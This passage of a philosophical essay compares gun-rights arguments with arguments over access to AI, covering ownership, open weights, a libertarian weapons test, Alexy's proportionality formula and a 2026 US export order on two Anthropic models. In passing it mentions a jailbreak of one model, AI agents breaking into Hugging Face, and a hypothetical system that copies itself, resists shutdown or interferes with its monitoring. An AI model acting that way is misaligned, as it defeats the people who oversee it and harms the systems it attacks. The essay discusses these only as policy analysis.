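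Many owners would refuse to consent to the ban, and the 20,000 would have good reason to refuse. Crummett and Swenson compare them to people who know which suitcase they are in but cannot tell you. A doctor who knows that a drug will probably save an unconscious patient should give it, even if the patient knows of an allergy but can't tell the doctor. By the same reasoning, a state that has done what it can to find the exceptions should act on what it knows.

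### What self-defence is for

The reasoning about suitcases assumes that people care mainly about staying safe. If safety were all that mattered, the same reasoning would also seem to allow the sheriff to frame the unknown driver. Crummett and Swenson consider the similar problem of a government that kills a hundred people in medical experiments to prevent 101 deaths from disease. They suggest that people may have stronger reasons to avoid being killed by their own government than to avoid dying from disease. A similar reply would work for the driver, since people also care about not being punished for something they did not do.

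But gun owners can then say that they, too, care about more than how safe they are. Lester Hunt, quoted in a Mises Institute review, calls self-defence an "option right", a right to do something or not, as one chooses. On his view, someone who may no longer defend herself has lost something even if she has become safer. In *Defense with dignity* (2022), Dan Demetriou bases a right to guns on the dignity of resisting an attacker and argues that violence is sometimes the most dignified way to resist.

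Crummett and Swenson do not rule out such reasons, but doubt that they justify giving up much safety. Avoiding an attack seems at least as dignified as fighting one off. They say that if the reasons count, a ban might have to do somewhat more good than harm, but not many times more. This position seems the most plausible. The ban in the example prevents five killings for each one it causes, which is enough to outweigh a moderate loss of dignity or choice, though it would not be enough if disarming someone were comparable to killing her.

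### Whether a ban would work

All of this depends on whether a ban would reduce killings, and Crummett and Swenson acknowledge that their argument doesn't show it would. The United States has far more guns and far more homicides than other rich democracies, but it differs from them in many other ways. Huemer wrote in 2019 that places within the country with stricter gun laws and fewer guns tend to have more crime. That doesn't show that the laws cause the crime, since places with a lot of crime may pass stricter laws.

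The two sides also disagree about how often people use guns to defend themselves. In 2003 Huemer cited a survey estimating that people do so 2.5 million times a year, usually without firing a shot. Critics reply that a few false reports in a survey can enormously inflate the estimate for a rare event. Bernstein relied on a summary's claim that no peer-reviewed study had found that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increased murder, rape or robbery. That claim is out of date. John Donohue and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten years after a state adopted such a law, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

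Huemer considers the evidence inconclusive on most questions and thinks a ban is therefore unjustified, because a state needs strong evidence of a large benefit before it violates rights. His conclusion follows only if the ban is as serious a violation as he claims. If it is more like an ordinary safety regulation, a state could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

He also warns against judging a law as if everyone will obey it. Americans owned about 270 million guns when he wrote in 2016, and a gun can work for a century. People who own guns for hunting or protection are more likely to hand them in than armed robbers are. In the invented country, the risk might therefore fall only from 5 to 4.8 in 100,000, or even rise. Possession offences would let the police prosecute the robbers they caught, but by then the harmless owners would already have disarmed.

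In *Private Guns and Public Safety* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Chetan Cetty argues that Huemer and others set too high a standard for justifying gun laws. A handgun protects its owner only when attacks are fairly rare and predictable, and the state keeps them rare. If widespread gun ownership undermines the state's ability to keep order, it also undermines the self-defence that owners want guns for. Cetty concludes that supporters of strict laws need only show that easy access to guns threatens public safety in this way. That may still be hard to show. The United States has more guns than people, and although its murder rate is high for a rich country, most Americans do not live in anything like a state of war.

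### Guns as a check on tyranny

Some people want guns as protection against the government, on the view that armed citizens deter it from becoming tyrannical. PhilPapers' *Gun Control*, a guide to the literature, names Samuel Wheeler's 1999 work as the key defence of this view. McMahan has replied that people with handguns are no match for a modern army, and that a liberal democracy such as the United States will not become so tyrannical that its citizens need to fight it.

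Neither reply settles the matter, because soldiers may refuse to fire on their own people, and even a small chance of dictatorship is worth guarding against. The more serious problem is that armed citizens may rise against an elected government because they wrongly believe it is tyrannical. Unarmed resistance has also succeeded more often. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that about half of the major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

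Guns have sometimes protected people from local oppression without a revolution. In Monroe, North Carolina, in 1957, the Ku Klux Klan drove motorcades through black neighbourhoods. One motorcade, escorted by the chief of police, approached the house of Albert Perry, a civil rights leader. Armed men guarding the house fired on the motorcade, the Klansmen fled, and the city council banned the motorcades. Perry might have qualified for DeGrazia's exemption, since he was plainly in special danger, but he would have had to apply to officials in a city whose police chief had escorted the Klan.

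### What could carry over to AI

Several premises in this dispute do not require an attacker, so people could also use them in arguments about AI:

- The presumption of liberty covers computers as well as guns.
- A restriction is more serious when it takes away something central to a person's life. Huemer says this of shooting, and Marta could say it of her research.
- The more serious the violation of a right, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. This premise alone does not tell us how serious it would be to take away an AI model.
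- A rule may be fair to the people it turns out to harm if it improved everyone's prospects on the information available. This is harder to say to Dewi about an export control, because officials know in advance that foreigners will lose access.
- Laws affect the people who obey them first, so a state should judge a ban by what would happen after some people broke it.

Other premises depend on self-defence or on the use of force:

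- The accomplice is close to a murderer because the victim would have saved his own life with the gun. No one is about to stab Dewi when she loses her subscription.
- Huemer's demand that a ban save many times as many lives as it costs relies on comparing the ban to murder. Without an attacker, that comparison needs some other support.
- McMahan's third party makes up for taking the gun by protecting the victim. Protecting Marta from violence would not make up for the loss of her research.
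- DeGrazia's exemption is for people whom the police cannot adequately protect. Owen's clinics might have a special need for a model, but it would be a need of another kind.
- Wheeler's argument requires citizens to be able to threaten their government with force, and whether AI could give them any comparable power is a separate question.

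## Where the comparison with guns fails

Some Americans see access to powerful technology as a modern version of the right to bear arms. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Boyle (2025) points out that the Second Amendment names a technology, "Arms". She describes technology in general as a form of force. Boyle, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, credits much of America's success to the belief that a technology is for everyone who wants to use it. She does not apply this to AI, but *OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, does. It argues that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First because AI is dangerous. It also argues that many people should have dangerous technology, and that its good effects will solve the problems its bad effects cause.

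American law gives this view little direct support. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home. But it took "arms" to mean weapons that a person can carry, and it left room for bans on "dangerous and unusual" ones. A language model is not obviously a weapon, and nobody can carry a data centre. The comparison makes more sense as a moral argument:

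1. People have a right to the means of protecting themselves and their liberties, even when those means are dangerous.
2. AI is becoming one of the most important of those means.
3. When a dangerous technology spreads widely, defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do.
4. So spreading AI widely makes people freer without making them less safe.
5. So the state should not restrict who may have it.

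Huemer's defence of gun ownership depends on a victim who needs the gun at once. The argument about frontier AI depends on what happens to a whole society when everyone has the technology, so it relies much more on premise 3.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the fullest case for premise 3 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he says, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, system owners would use theirs to improve security. Meta is acting on this view. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was publishing the weights of a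 model called Muse Glimmer and would soon publish those of a larger one.

Opposing lawyers balance each other because a judge hears both sides before deciding, but there is no judge between a hacker and a hospital. The hacker also needs only one way in, while the hospital's staff have to close them all. Zhang (2026) describes this asymmetry in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Zhang also reports that early polling suggests experts expect attackers to have the advantage, at least for now. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) finds that autonomous agents seem mainly to help attackers, though the same agents could test the security of organisations that cannot afford to hire a human tester.

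Defenders sometimes need a model of their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that commercial AI services rejected the team's requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that defenders who can inspect and adapt a model respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers.

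Commey mainly asks whom a restriction delays. In his illustrative figures, well-equipped attackers who could not get a given model would take about 13 months on average to find an adequate substitute, by stealing one, copying one or using a foreign release, and ordinary defenders would take about 17 months. If the chance of success is the same every month, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the model at the start would make a difference, at that date, to the other 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so on these figures publication helps defenders more.

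Amateur criminals change the result because most of them would never find a substitute, so nearly all of them gain from publication. If the AI model is equally useful to everyone, and a defender prevents as much harm as a well-equipped attacker causes, the amateurs as a group would need to do only about a ninth as much harm to cancel the defenders' lead. Commey's fuller model compares four policies, from access controlled by a company to almost unrestricted weights, and each is best under some assumptions. Nobody has yet measured the inputs needed to tell which assumptions are right.

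In biology, premise 3 is much less plausible. An article in the online magazine Persuasion observes that the AI that designs a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. But the design protects nobody until factories have made the vaccine and nurses have injected it. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after covid had killed more than a million and a half people. Zuckerberg is also more cautious about biology. He wants companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models, and governments to control the physical materials.

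Spreading a dangerous technology to everyone also arms the worst people. In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), the Australian security analyst David Wroe compares it to giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He was answering a July article by Zuckerberg, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises. In a version that Open Forum republished as *Balance of terror*, Wroe notes that Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and he doubts that anyone could find one among billions of people. Even if a balance eventually emerged, there might be terrible damage first. Wroe also thinks that if Zuckerberg's strategy needs an exception for biology, it cannot be very reliable for hacking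 either. That last point is too quick, because software owners can repair a weakness in hours, which is not possible for a weakness in the human body.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg partly answers Wroe by saying that the police and armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. This may be true, but it differs from the defence in premise 3 because it relies on the state remaining stronger than any private person. Open Source Defense, by contrast, objects to giving the government any control over AI models. Anyone who wants both safety and an armed citizenry has to explain how defenders would stay ahead of attackers when everyone has the same weapon.

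So premise 3 may be true for software whose owners can repair it quickly, but it is probably false for pathogens. The comparison with guns also assumes that a person can possess an AI system roughly as people possess guns.

### What makes a gun ownable

The best-known account of ownership is by the legal scholar Antony Honoré. Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, traces it to an essay in a 1961 collection. Honoré listed eleven "incidents", the rights and duties that a full owner normally has. The owner may possess the thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take income from it, and sell or destroy it. The law protects the owner against having it taken, lets it pass to heirs, and sets no end date on ownership. The owner must not use it harmfully, creditors can seize it for unpaid debts, and when a lesser right such as a lease runs out, that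 right returns to the owner.

Honoré thought a person could own something without having all eleven incidents of ownership. A person may own a painting that the law forbids them to export, or a house they can leave only to their children. But he treated possession as the foundation of the rest, and defined it as exclusive physical control, or as much of it as the nature of the thing allows.

Guns fit this account easily. A gun is one object in one place. Its owner can lock it away from other people, decide when it fires, and sell it or hand it to the police. If a court orders a violent husband to give up his pistol, he no longer has it once he complies. Investigators can often trace a gun through its serial number and a dealer's records. Each shot also does limited harm. This limit is not on Honoré's list, but it makes the duty to prevent harm much easier for an owner to meet.

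Gun designs can also spread as files. In 2013 an American group published the design of a plastic pistol for home 3D printers, and people downloaded it about 100,000 times before the government had it removed two days later. Nobody could recall those copies, but each printed gun was still a single object that its owner controlled. Anyone who wanted one had to print it, find ammunition and take it to wherever they meant to use it.

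An AI system can differ from a gun in all of these respects, depending on which part of it a person has.

### Four cases

Dewi has only a password and a contract. She decides what to ask the model, but the company that runs it has the exclusive control that Honoré considered the foundation of ownership.

Marta has the actual weights. Locking her laboratory keeps people away only from her copy. Commey describes weights as non-rival, which means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. This helps Owen's clinics, but it also means that deleting one copy does not make the weights unavailable if others exist.

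Someone who has a model's weights may not be able to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A terrorist with a copy on a portable drive but no such hardware has something like a rifle without a barrel. But he can rent the processors, and someone will probably make a smaller version of the model.

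Of the four cases, a training cluster is most like a gun. It is one or more very large physical objects, with locked doors and an owner who can turn it off. AI developers can work anywhere with an internet connection, unlike workers in a gun factory, as a reader points out in a comment on Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*. But the machines they connect to are still in a particular place. The cluster's owner therefore has an ordinary property right in it, subject to the usual limits.

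The comparison with guns would be weakest for an AI system smarter than its makers. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares such a system with a nuclear weapon in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and that a superintelligent system could do all three. Nobody has built such a system, so his claim about it is a forecast.

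The table shows how far each case shares a gun's features. The holder is the customer in the first AI column and the company that built the system in the last.

| Feature | Gun | Model reached through a service | Downloaded weights | Training cluster | System smarter than its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object in one place | Yes | No, it runs on the company's servers | No, there may be thousands of copies | Yes, or a few sites | Perhaps at first, but it might copy itself |
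| Holder can exclude others | Yes | No, but the company can exclude the holder | Only from the holder's own copy | Yes | Not reliably |
| Holder decides what it does | Yes | Mostly, within the company's limits | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Holder can surrender it | Yes | Can only give up access | Only the holder's own copy | Yes | Not if it resists |
| Others can trace it | Often | Yes, through the company's records | Rarely | Yes | Uncertain |
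| One use does limited harm | Yes | Usually | Usually, with today's models | Depends on what it trains | No |

A capability is non-ownable here if nobody can control it the way people control guns, regardless of who has legal title to it. A court might well say that a company owns its model's weights as a trade secret even after a thief has posted them online. The table gives three reasons why a capability may be non-ownable, and they affect Dewi, Owen and the builders of a superhuman system differently.

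### Access that someone else can revoke

If a government cuts off Dewi's subscription, it has not confiscated anything she owns. She is like a reader whose library has cancelled her card. The reader never owned the books, but she can still ask why the library excluded her and not her neighbour, and whether it could have given her notice. Dewi's complaint is about fair treatment and the work she can no longer do, and property arguments add very little to it.

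Revocable access helps Dewi in another way. Since the company can stop a customer who tries to build a weapon, the state has less reason to keep everyone else out. Similarly, a shooting range that rents guns and keeps an instructor beside each customer can safely admit people who might not qualify to own a gun. Dewi gives up independence, but in return the state can deal with dangerous customers without banning her too.

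Gun owners who see the government as a threat care most about that lost independence. Open Source Defense complains that users lost access to Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days in the summer of 2026. A weapon that the government can have switched off does not protect its owner from the government. People who want AI as a check on the state therefore need their own weights and hardware, and a right to buy a subscription would not be enough.

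### Copies that nobody can recall

Police can confiscate a gun more reliably than an AI model, because a model can be copied. Suppose a developer learns that someone who downloaded his model is planning an attack. He can call the police, as a gun dealer could, but they may find ten copies on the suspect's machines and miss an eleventh.

Owen therefore has to take whatever care he owes to strangers before he publishes. Honoré's duty to prevent harmful use normally lasts as long as the ownership does, and a dog owner who discovers that the dog bites can start using a muzzle. Because Owen can't withdraw the model once he has published it, he has a reason to test it more carefully than a company that could withdraw it next week, and the state has a reason to ask for those tests in advance. How much testing is enough still depends on what the model can do, and one that only summarises medical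 notes might need very little.

Marta has the same kind of file, but she has not published anything. If a thousand strangers already have the model, taking her copy removes one of the safest and leaves the rest. The strongest objection is to publishing a dangerous model, and it hardly applies to someone who only keeps a copy offline. Legislators who want to ban open weights should distinguish between publishing a model and keeping a copy.

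Some people support releasing models precisely because nobody can recall the copies. One reader of Open Source Defense argues that campaigners won the right to use strong encryption in the 1990s mainly because governments could not stop the software from spreading. Owen's clinics benefit in the same way, since no company or official can take their model away overnight. The benefits of a release are therefore as permanent as its harms. But a clinic that loses a model can usually get another, while people killed with the help of one cannot come back, so when the two risks are about equally likely, it makes sense to worry more about the harm.

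### A system that its holder cannot direct

A system that pursued its own goals and could resist its makers would raise a more basic difficulty. Here the argument runs:

1. A right to possess something protects the holder's power to control it, by using it as they choose and keeping others from using it.
2. Nobody who had a system smarter than its makers would have that power over it.
3. So a right to possess things does not protect having such a system.

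Premise 1 explains why the right to own a gun is worth having. A woman who keeps a pistol by her bed wants to decide whether it fires and at whom. If the pistol chose its own targets, keeping it would not be a way to defend herself, and it might be a threat to her.

Zuckerberg accepts something close to premise 2. In Meta's essay, he writes that an AI that is improving itself is by definition directing and advancing its own goals. He thinks this need not be harmful if people direct most of the world's computing power and competing systems check each other. But he also says such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. If it had only 1 per cent of the world's computing power and used it 100 times as efficiently, it would slightly outmatch the other 99 per cent. The balance would then depend on everyone else making the same discovery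 at about the same time. An article in the technology newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has replaced the question of whether people can control these systems with the question of which people have them.

The same problem undermines a slogan that Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adapts from the gun debate: if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. Outlaws with guns are dangerous because they can aim them. An outlaw who built a system that nobody could direct would endanger everyone, but he would not be better armed than his neighbours, and they would not be safer if they built one too.

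A serious objection to premise 1 is that people own some things they cannot direct. A zoo owns its tigers, though no keeper can control what a tiger wants. Roman law, followed by many later legal systems, held that a wild animal belongs to its captor only until it escapes and regains its natural liberty. The zoo possesses the tiger because the cage holds it, and a company might similarly possess a superhuman system for as long as it could contain it. The argument would then apply only if the system could escape. Those who want to ban superintelligence expect that it could. Their opponents can reasonably ask for evidence, but a company that asserts a right to keep such a system should have to show that its containment is strong enough.

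Some libertarians raise a different objection, that merely possessing a weapon violates nobody's rights. Lester Hunt argues this for guns in an essay reviewed by the Mises Institute, and Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, extend it to nuclear weapons. They say that only acts can violate rights and that possession is a condition, not an act. On this view, a man with a hydrogen bomb in his basement wrongs nobody until he does something with it.

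Their own account of possession makes this hard to apply to a superhuman system. They take it from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a nineteenth-century German jurist, who held that a person possesses a thing when they can physically deal with it and exclude everyone else from doing so. Someone who built an uncontrollable system would not meet that condition for long. Building the system is also an act, so even someone who thinks possession can never be a wrong has to ask whether the builder may impose the risk.

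This conclusion rules out only the argument from a right to possess things. The general presumption of liberty and the freedom of inquiry still apply, so a state that wanted to forbid people from building such a system would still need evidence of danger. But it would not need to outweigh a right comparable to the right to own a gun.

### The nuclear comparison

Most defenders of gun rights have already had to decide where the right to own weapons stops. Christopher Freiman, a libertarian philosopher, imagines a man named Bobby who builds an atomic bomb from materials he legitimately owns. According to the Mises Institute, Freiman takes it for granted that Bobby should not have the bomb, since it endangers his neighbours even if he never plans to use it. Yet the usual arguments for gun rights seem to protect Bobby, because he owns the materials and could say he wants the bomb for self-defence.

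The usual reason for treating nuclear weapons differently from guns is that nobody can aim them only at the guilty. Rothbard (1963) makes this argument in *War, Peace, and the State*, and in a passage reproduced on the Mises Institute website he calls the contrast with a rifle a "difference in kind". An article on the Indian libertarian site Spontaneous Order defends guns but excludes nuclear weapons for the same reason. A few people do not exclude them. The Voluntaryist's *From Slingshot to Nukes* names the newspaper columnist Vin Suprynowicz as the main defender of private nuclear weapons, and Fegley and Dominiak would leave Bobby alone unless he had made some agreement with his neighbours.

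*Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (Block and Block 2000) works out the test in most detail. Under this test, a weapon is legitimate if its user can confine its force to aggressors, which depends on how many innocent people are nearby. If a thousand people lived widely scattered across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb, but in a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, the law could forbid even a pistol. The test fits AI surprisingly well, since an agent connected to the internet is within reach of almost every hospital, bank and power station, whereas Marta's isolated machines are closer to the Jupiter case.

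Today's models would usually pass this test. A person can use one to attack a single company, just as a person can fire a rifle at a single target. Some computer worms would fail it because they spread to every vulnerable machine they find. A contagious pathogen designed with a model's help would also fail. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for models that can provide such weapons, and it is weak for the model that checks Dewi's sums.

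Block and Block exempt nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that study deadly viruses from their test because none of them is a weapon, even though an accident at any of them could kill bystanders. An AI company might try to use this exception by saying that its model is not a weapon either. That is a fair description of most models, but the company can then no longer rely on the comparison with guns. A model that counts as arms has to pass the test for arms, and if it is more like an aircraft, its owner can expect to be regulated as airlines are, with inspections, licences and rules about who may fly.

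A superhuman system would fail the test for a different reason from a bomb. It might choose its targets very precisely, but its owner would not be the one choosing them. Bobby's bomb at least stays in the basement until somebody sets it off. A weapon's force can be confined to aggressors only if a person aims it, so those who exclude nuclear weapons on Rothbard's grounds also have a reason to exclude a system that nobody can direct. This argument will not persuade anyone who accepts private nuclear weapons.

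### Are today's models tools?

AI companies and their investors often reply that no such machine exists. In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". More than a billion people now use AI, and nearly all of them get roughly what they asked for. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that control is imperfect, but this is true of other tools. Chainsaws, for example, sometimes kick back towards the person holding them, and we still call them tools and let people buy them.

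This reply fully covers Dewi, who asks a question and reads the answer. It also covers Marta, as long as her machines really are offline, because she can end any experiment by cutting the power. It covers Owen's clinics while they use his model. It does not cover the copies Owen has published, because he cannot get them back, however obedient each one is, just as he could not get back a million perfectly reliable rifles he had left in the street.

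The reply works less well for a company running thousands of agents with access to the internet. Each agent may do as the company wishes almost every time, but the company has to notice the exceptions, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face to tell it about one of them. The agents certainly belong to the company, and this is a reason to require it to contain them better.

The reply does not help with a system smarter than its makers, because evidence about tools that people can switch off does not show that they could switch off a system that acted to prevent it. Nobody has a precise test for the difficult cases in between, but a reasonable rough test is whether the holder could stop the system without its cooperation. Marta can stop hers by pulling a plug. A company could not stop a system that had copied itself to machines around the world, or had learned to interfere with its own monitoring, even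 if the system had followed every instruction until then.

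## Proportionality, tested on the June 2026 order against two AI models

A state may have a good reason to restrict an AI system and still restrict it too much. Courts in much of the world handle this problem with a test called proportionality, which Prussian judges first developed to keep the police in check. The test has four steps, and a restriction has to pass all of them:

1. The state must have a legitimate aim. Public safety is one, and racial "purity" is not.
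2. The restriction must be suitable, which means that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary. If another measure would achieve the aim at least as well and interfere less with people's rights, the state must use that one, which lawyers call the least restrictive means.
4. The burden on people's rights must not outweigh what the restriction achieves.

Some lawyers count three steps because they treat the legitimate aim as part of suitability. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, points out that the requirements are the same either way.

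The legal philosopher Robert Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* describes two German cases, one in which a restriction failed at the second step and one in which a restriction failed at the third. In the first, a law required people to pass a shooting test even if they wanted a licence only for falconry. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down as unsuitable because being able to shoot does not help anyone hunt with a falcon. In the second, a rule banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, in case shoppers took them for chocolate. The ban was suitable because it prevented that mistake, but the court found it unnecessary because a label would have worked just as well.

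European Union regulators must already follow the principle of proportionality when they deal with AI companies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how much testing the principle lets them demand from a model's developer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would apply the same principle to private websites that block their customers' AI agents. American judges use other tests, such as strict scrutiny, but the four steps of proportionality can still serve as a moral test of an American order.

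### Two things the test is not

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, usually in money, and selects the option with the largest surplus. Suppose a street preacher annoys a million commuters, each of whom would pay one cent a year to be rid of him, while he would pay $5,000 a year to carry on. Banning him produces a surplus of $5,000. The ban would still fail the fourth step, because silencing him seriously interferes with his freedom and a cent's worth of quiet is a trivial reason to do it, however many people enjoy the quiet. But the four steps are less demanding in one respect, because a restriction can pass them without being the best policy available.

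Proportionality also limits self-defence, but there the person harmed is the attacker. Most people think you may kill three men who are trying to murder you if nothing less will stop them, but hardly anyone thinks you may kill three bystanders to save yourself. Dewi has attacked nobody, so a state that takes something from her to stop a foreign hacker is like a defender who harms a bystander, and it can't claim the wide latitude that people have against their attackers.

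### Alexy's weight formula

The fourth step is the hardest to apply, because judges have to compare very different things. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that they have no rational standard for doing so and therefore weigh arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, answered with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

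The top line describes the right the state is restricting. I₁ is how severely the restriction interferes with it, A₁ is how important the right is in general, and R₁ is how reliable the evidence of the interference is. The bottom line describes the interest the state wants to protect. I₂ is how badly that interest would suffer without the restriction, A₂ is its general importance, and R₂ is the reliability of the evidence.

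Alexy scores severity as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, and evidence as 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the right prevails and the restriction is disproportionate, while below 1 the restriction stands. If W is exactly 1, the two sides are level and the state may choose. Borowski notes that the structure of the test does not require giving the government the benefit of a tie, which is a separate decision that somebody has to defend.

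One of Alexy's examples concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult did moderate harm at most, since the magazine had given other public figures similar silly titles, so free expression prevailed by at least 4 to 2. It considered the second insult a serious humiliation, which made the score 4 to 4, and it let the lower court's decision on that insult stand.

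For AI, suppose that the liberty at stake and public safety are equally important in general, so A₁ and A₂ cancel out, and that the burden on the restricted person is certain. The danger is serious, but the evidence for it scores only ¼.

New York's duty to register is a light burden, so the result is (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × ¼), or 1 to 1, and the state may choose. A ban that ended Marta's research would be a serious burden, so the result would be (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ¼), or 4 to 1, and the ban would fail.

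The table gives the score for each combination when the danger is serious.

| Evidence of the danger | Light burden | Moderate burden | Serious burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Plausible | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Not evidently false | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Better evidence therefore permits heavier restrictions, which Alexy also states as a general law. But even when the evidence is reliable, a serious danger can at most balance a serious burden.

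The formula doesn't determine the scores that go into it, and Alexy accepts that each one stands for a judgement that people have to defend by argument. In a case about cannabis, the Constitutional Court found the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers merely plausible, yet upheld the ban. Alexy infers that the ban interfered with liberty at most moderately, since a serious interference would have given a result of 2 and the ban would have failed. Someone imprisoned for possessing cannabis might call the interference serious. Petersen adds in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* that Alexy's theory only partly matches what the German court does. The formula is useful mainly because it shows which judgement decides a case.

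### Where the scale runs out

A cyberattack that closed a city's hospitals for a week would score 4 because it would do serious harm. So would human extinction, because 4 is the highest score.

Alexy offers a finer scale with nine grades, whose values double from 1 to 256. He gives life imprisonment as an example of a burden in the top grade, so even this scale would score one prisoner's lost freedom the same as the deaths of eight billion people. He rejects a continuous scale because judges can explain why a harm is moderately serious but not why it scores 0.73.

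The choice of scale can also reverse the result on the same facts. On the three-grade scale, a moderate burden imposed to prevent extinction on the weakest evidence gives a result of 2, and the restriction fails. On the nine-grade scale, a burden in the middle grade has a value of 16 and extinction has a value of 256. With the same weak evidence, the result is 16 ÷ (256 × ¼), or ¼, and the restriction passes comfortably.

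The formula also has no separate term for probability. R₂ measures the quality of the evidence, and people can have excellent evidence that something is very unlikely, such as winning a lottery. For a possible catastrophe, expected deaths are a much better measure of the size of the harm, but calculating them requires an estimate of the probability. An article in Lawfare argues that only the most radical libertarian would wait for exact figures before addressing a catastrophic risk. That seems right, but it leaves open how heavy a restriction the state may impose in the meantime.

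### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in software before criminals did. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

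The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, until further notice, it would need a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, with civil and criminal penalties for violations (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

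Lutnick gave a reason for the order, but not the facts behind it. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the concern, and the company had to infer that it was about the jailbreak.

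The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. By Anthropic's count, Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to a British member of parliament, hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. If Dewi's subscription was with Anthropic, she lost Fable at about nine on a Saturday morning, Surabaya time, but could still use the company's older models. Marta and Owen were unaffected because they work with downloaded weights.

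Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he let about a hundred American companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

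### Did the state have a legitimate aim?

Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services is a legitimate aim. Some critics doubted that this was the order's real aim, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

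Outsiders can rarely prove officials' motives, but they can use the later steps of the proportionality test to check how well a measure fits its stated aim. A poor fit is some evidence of another purpose.

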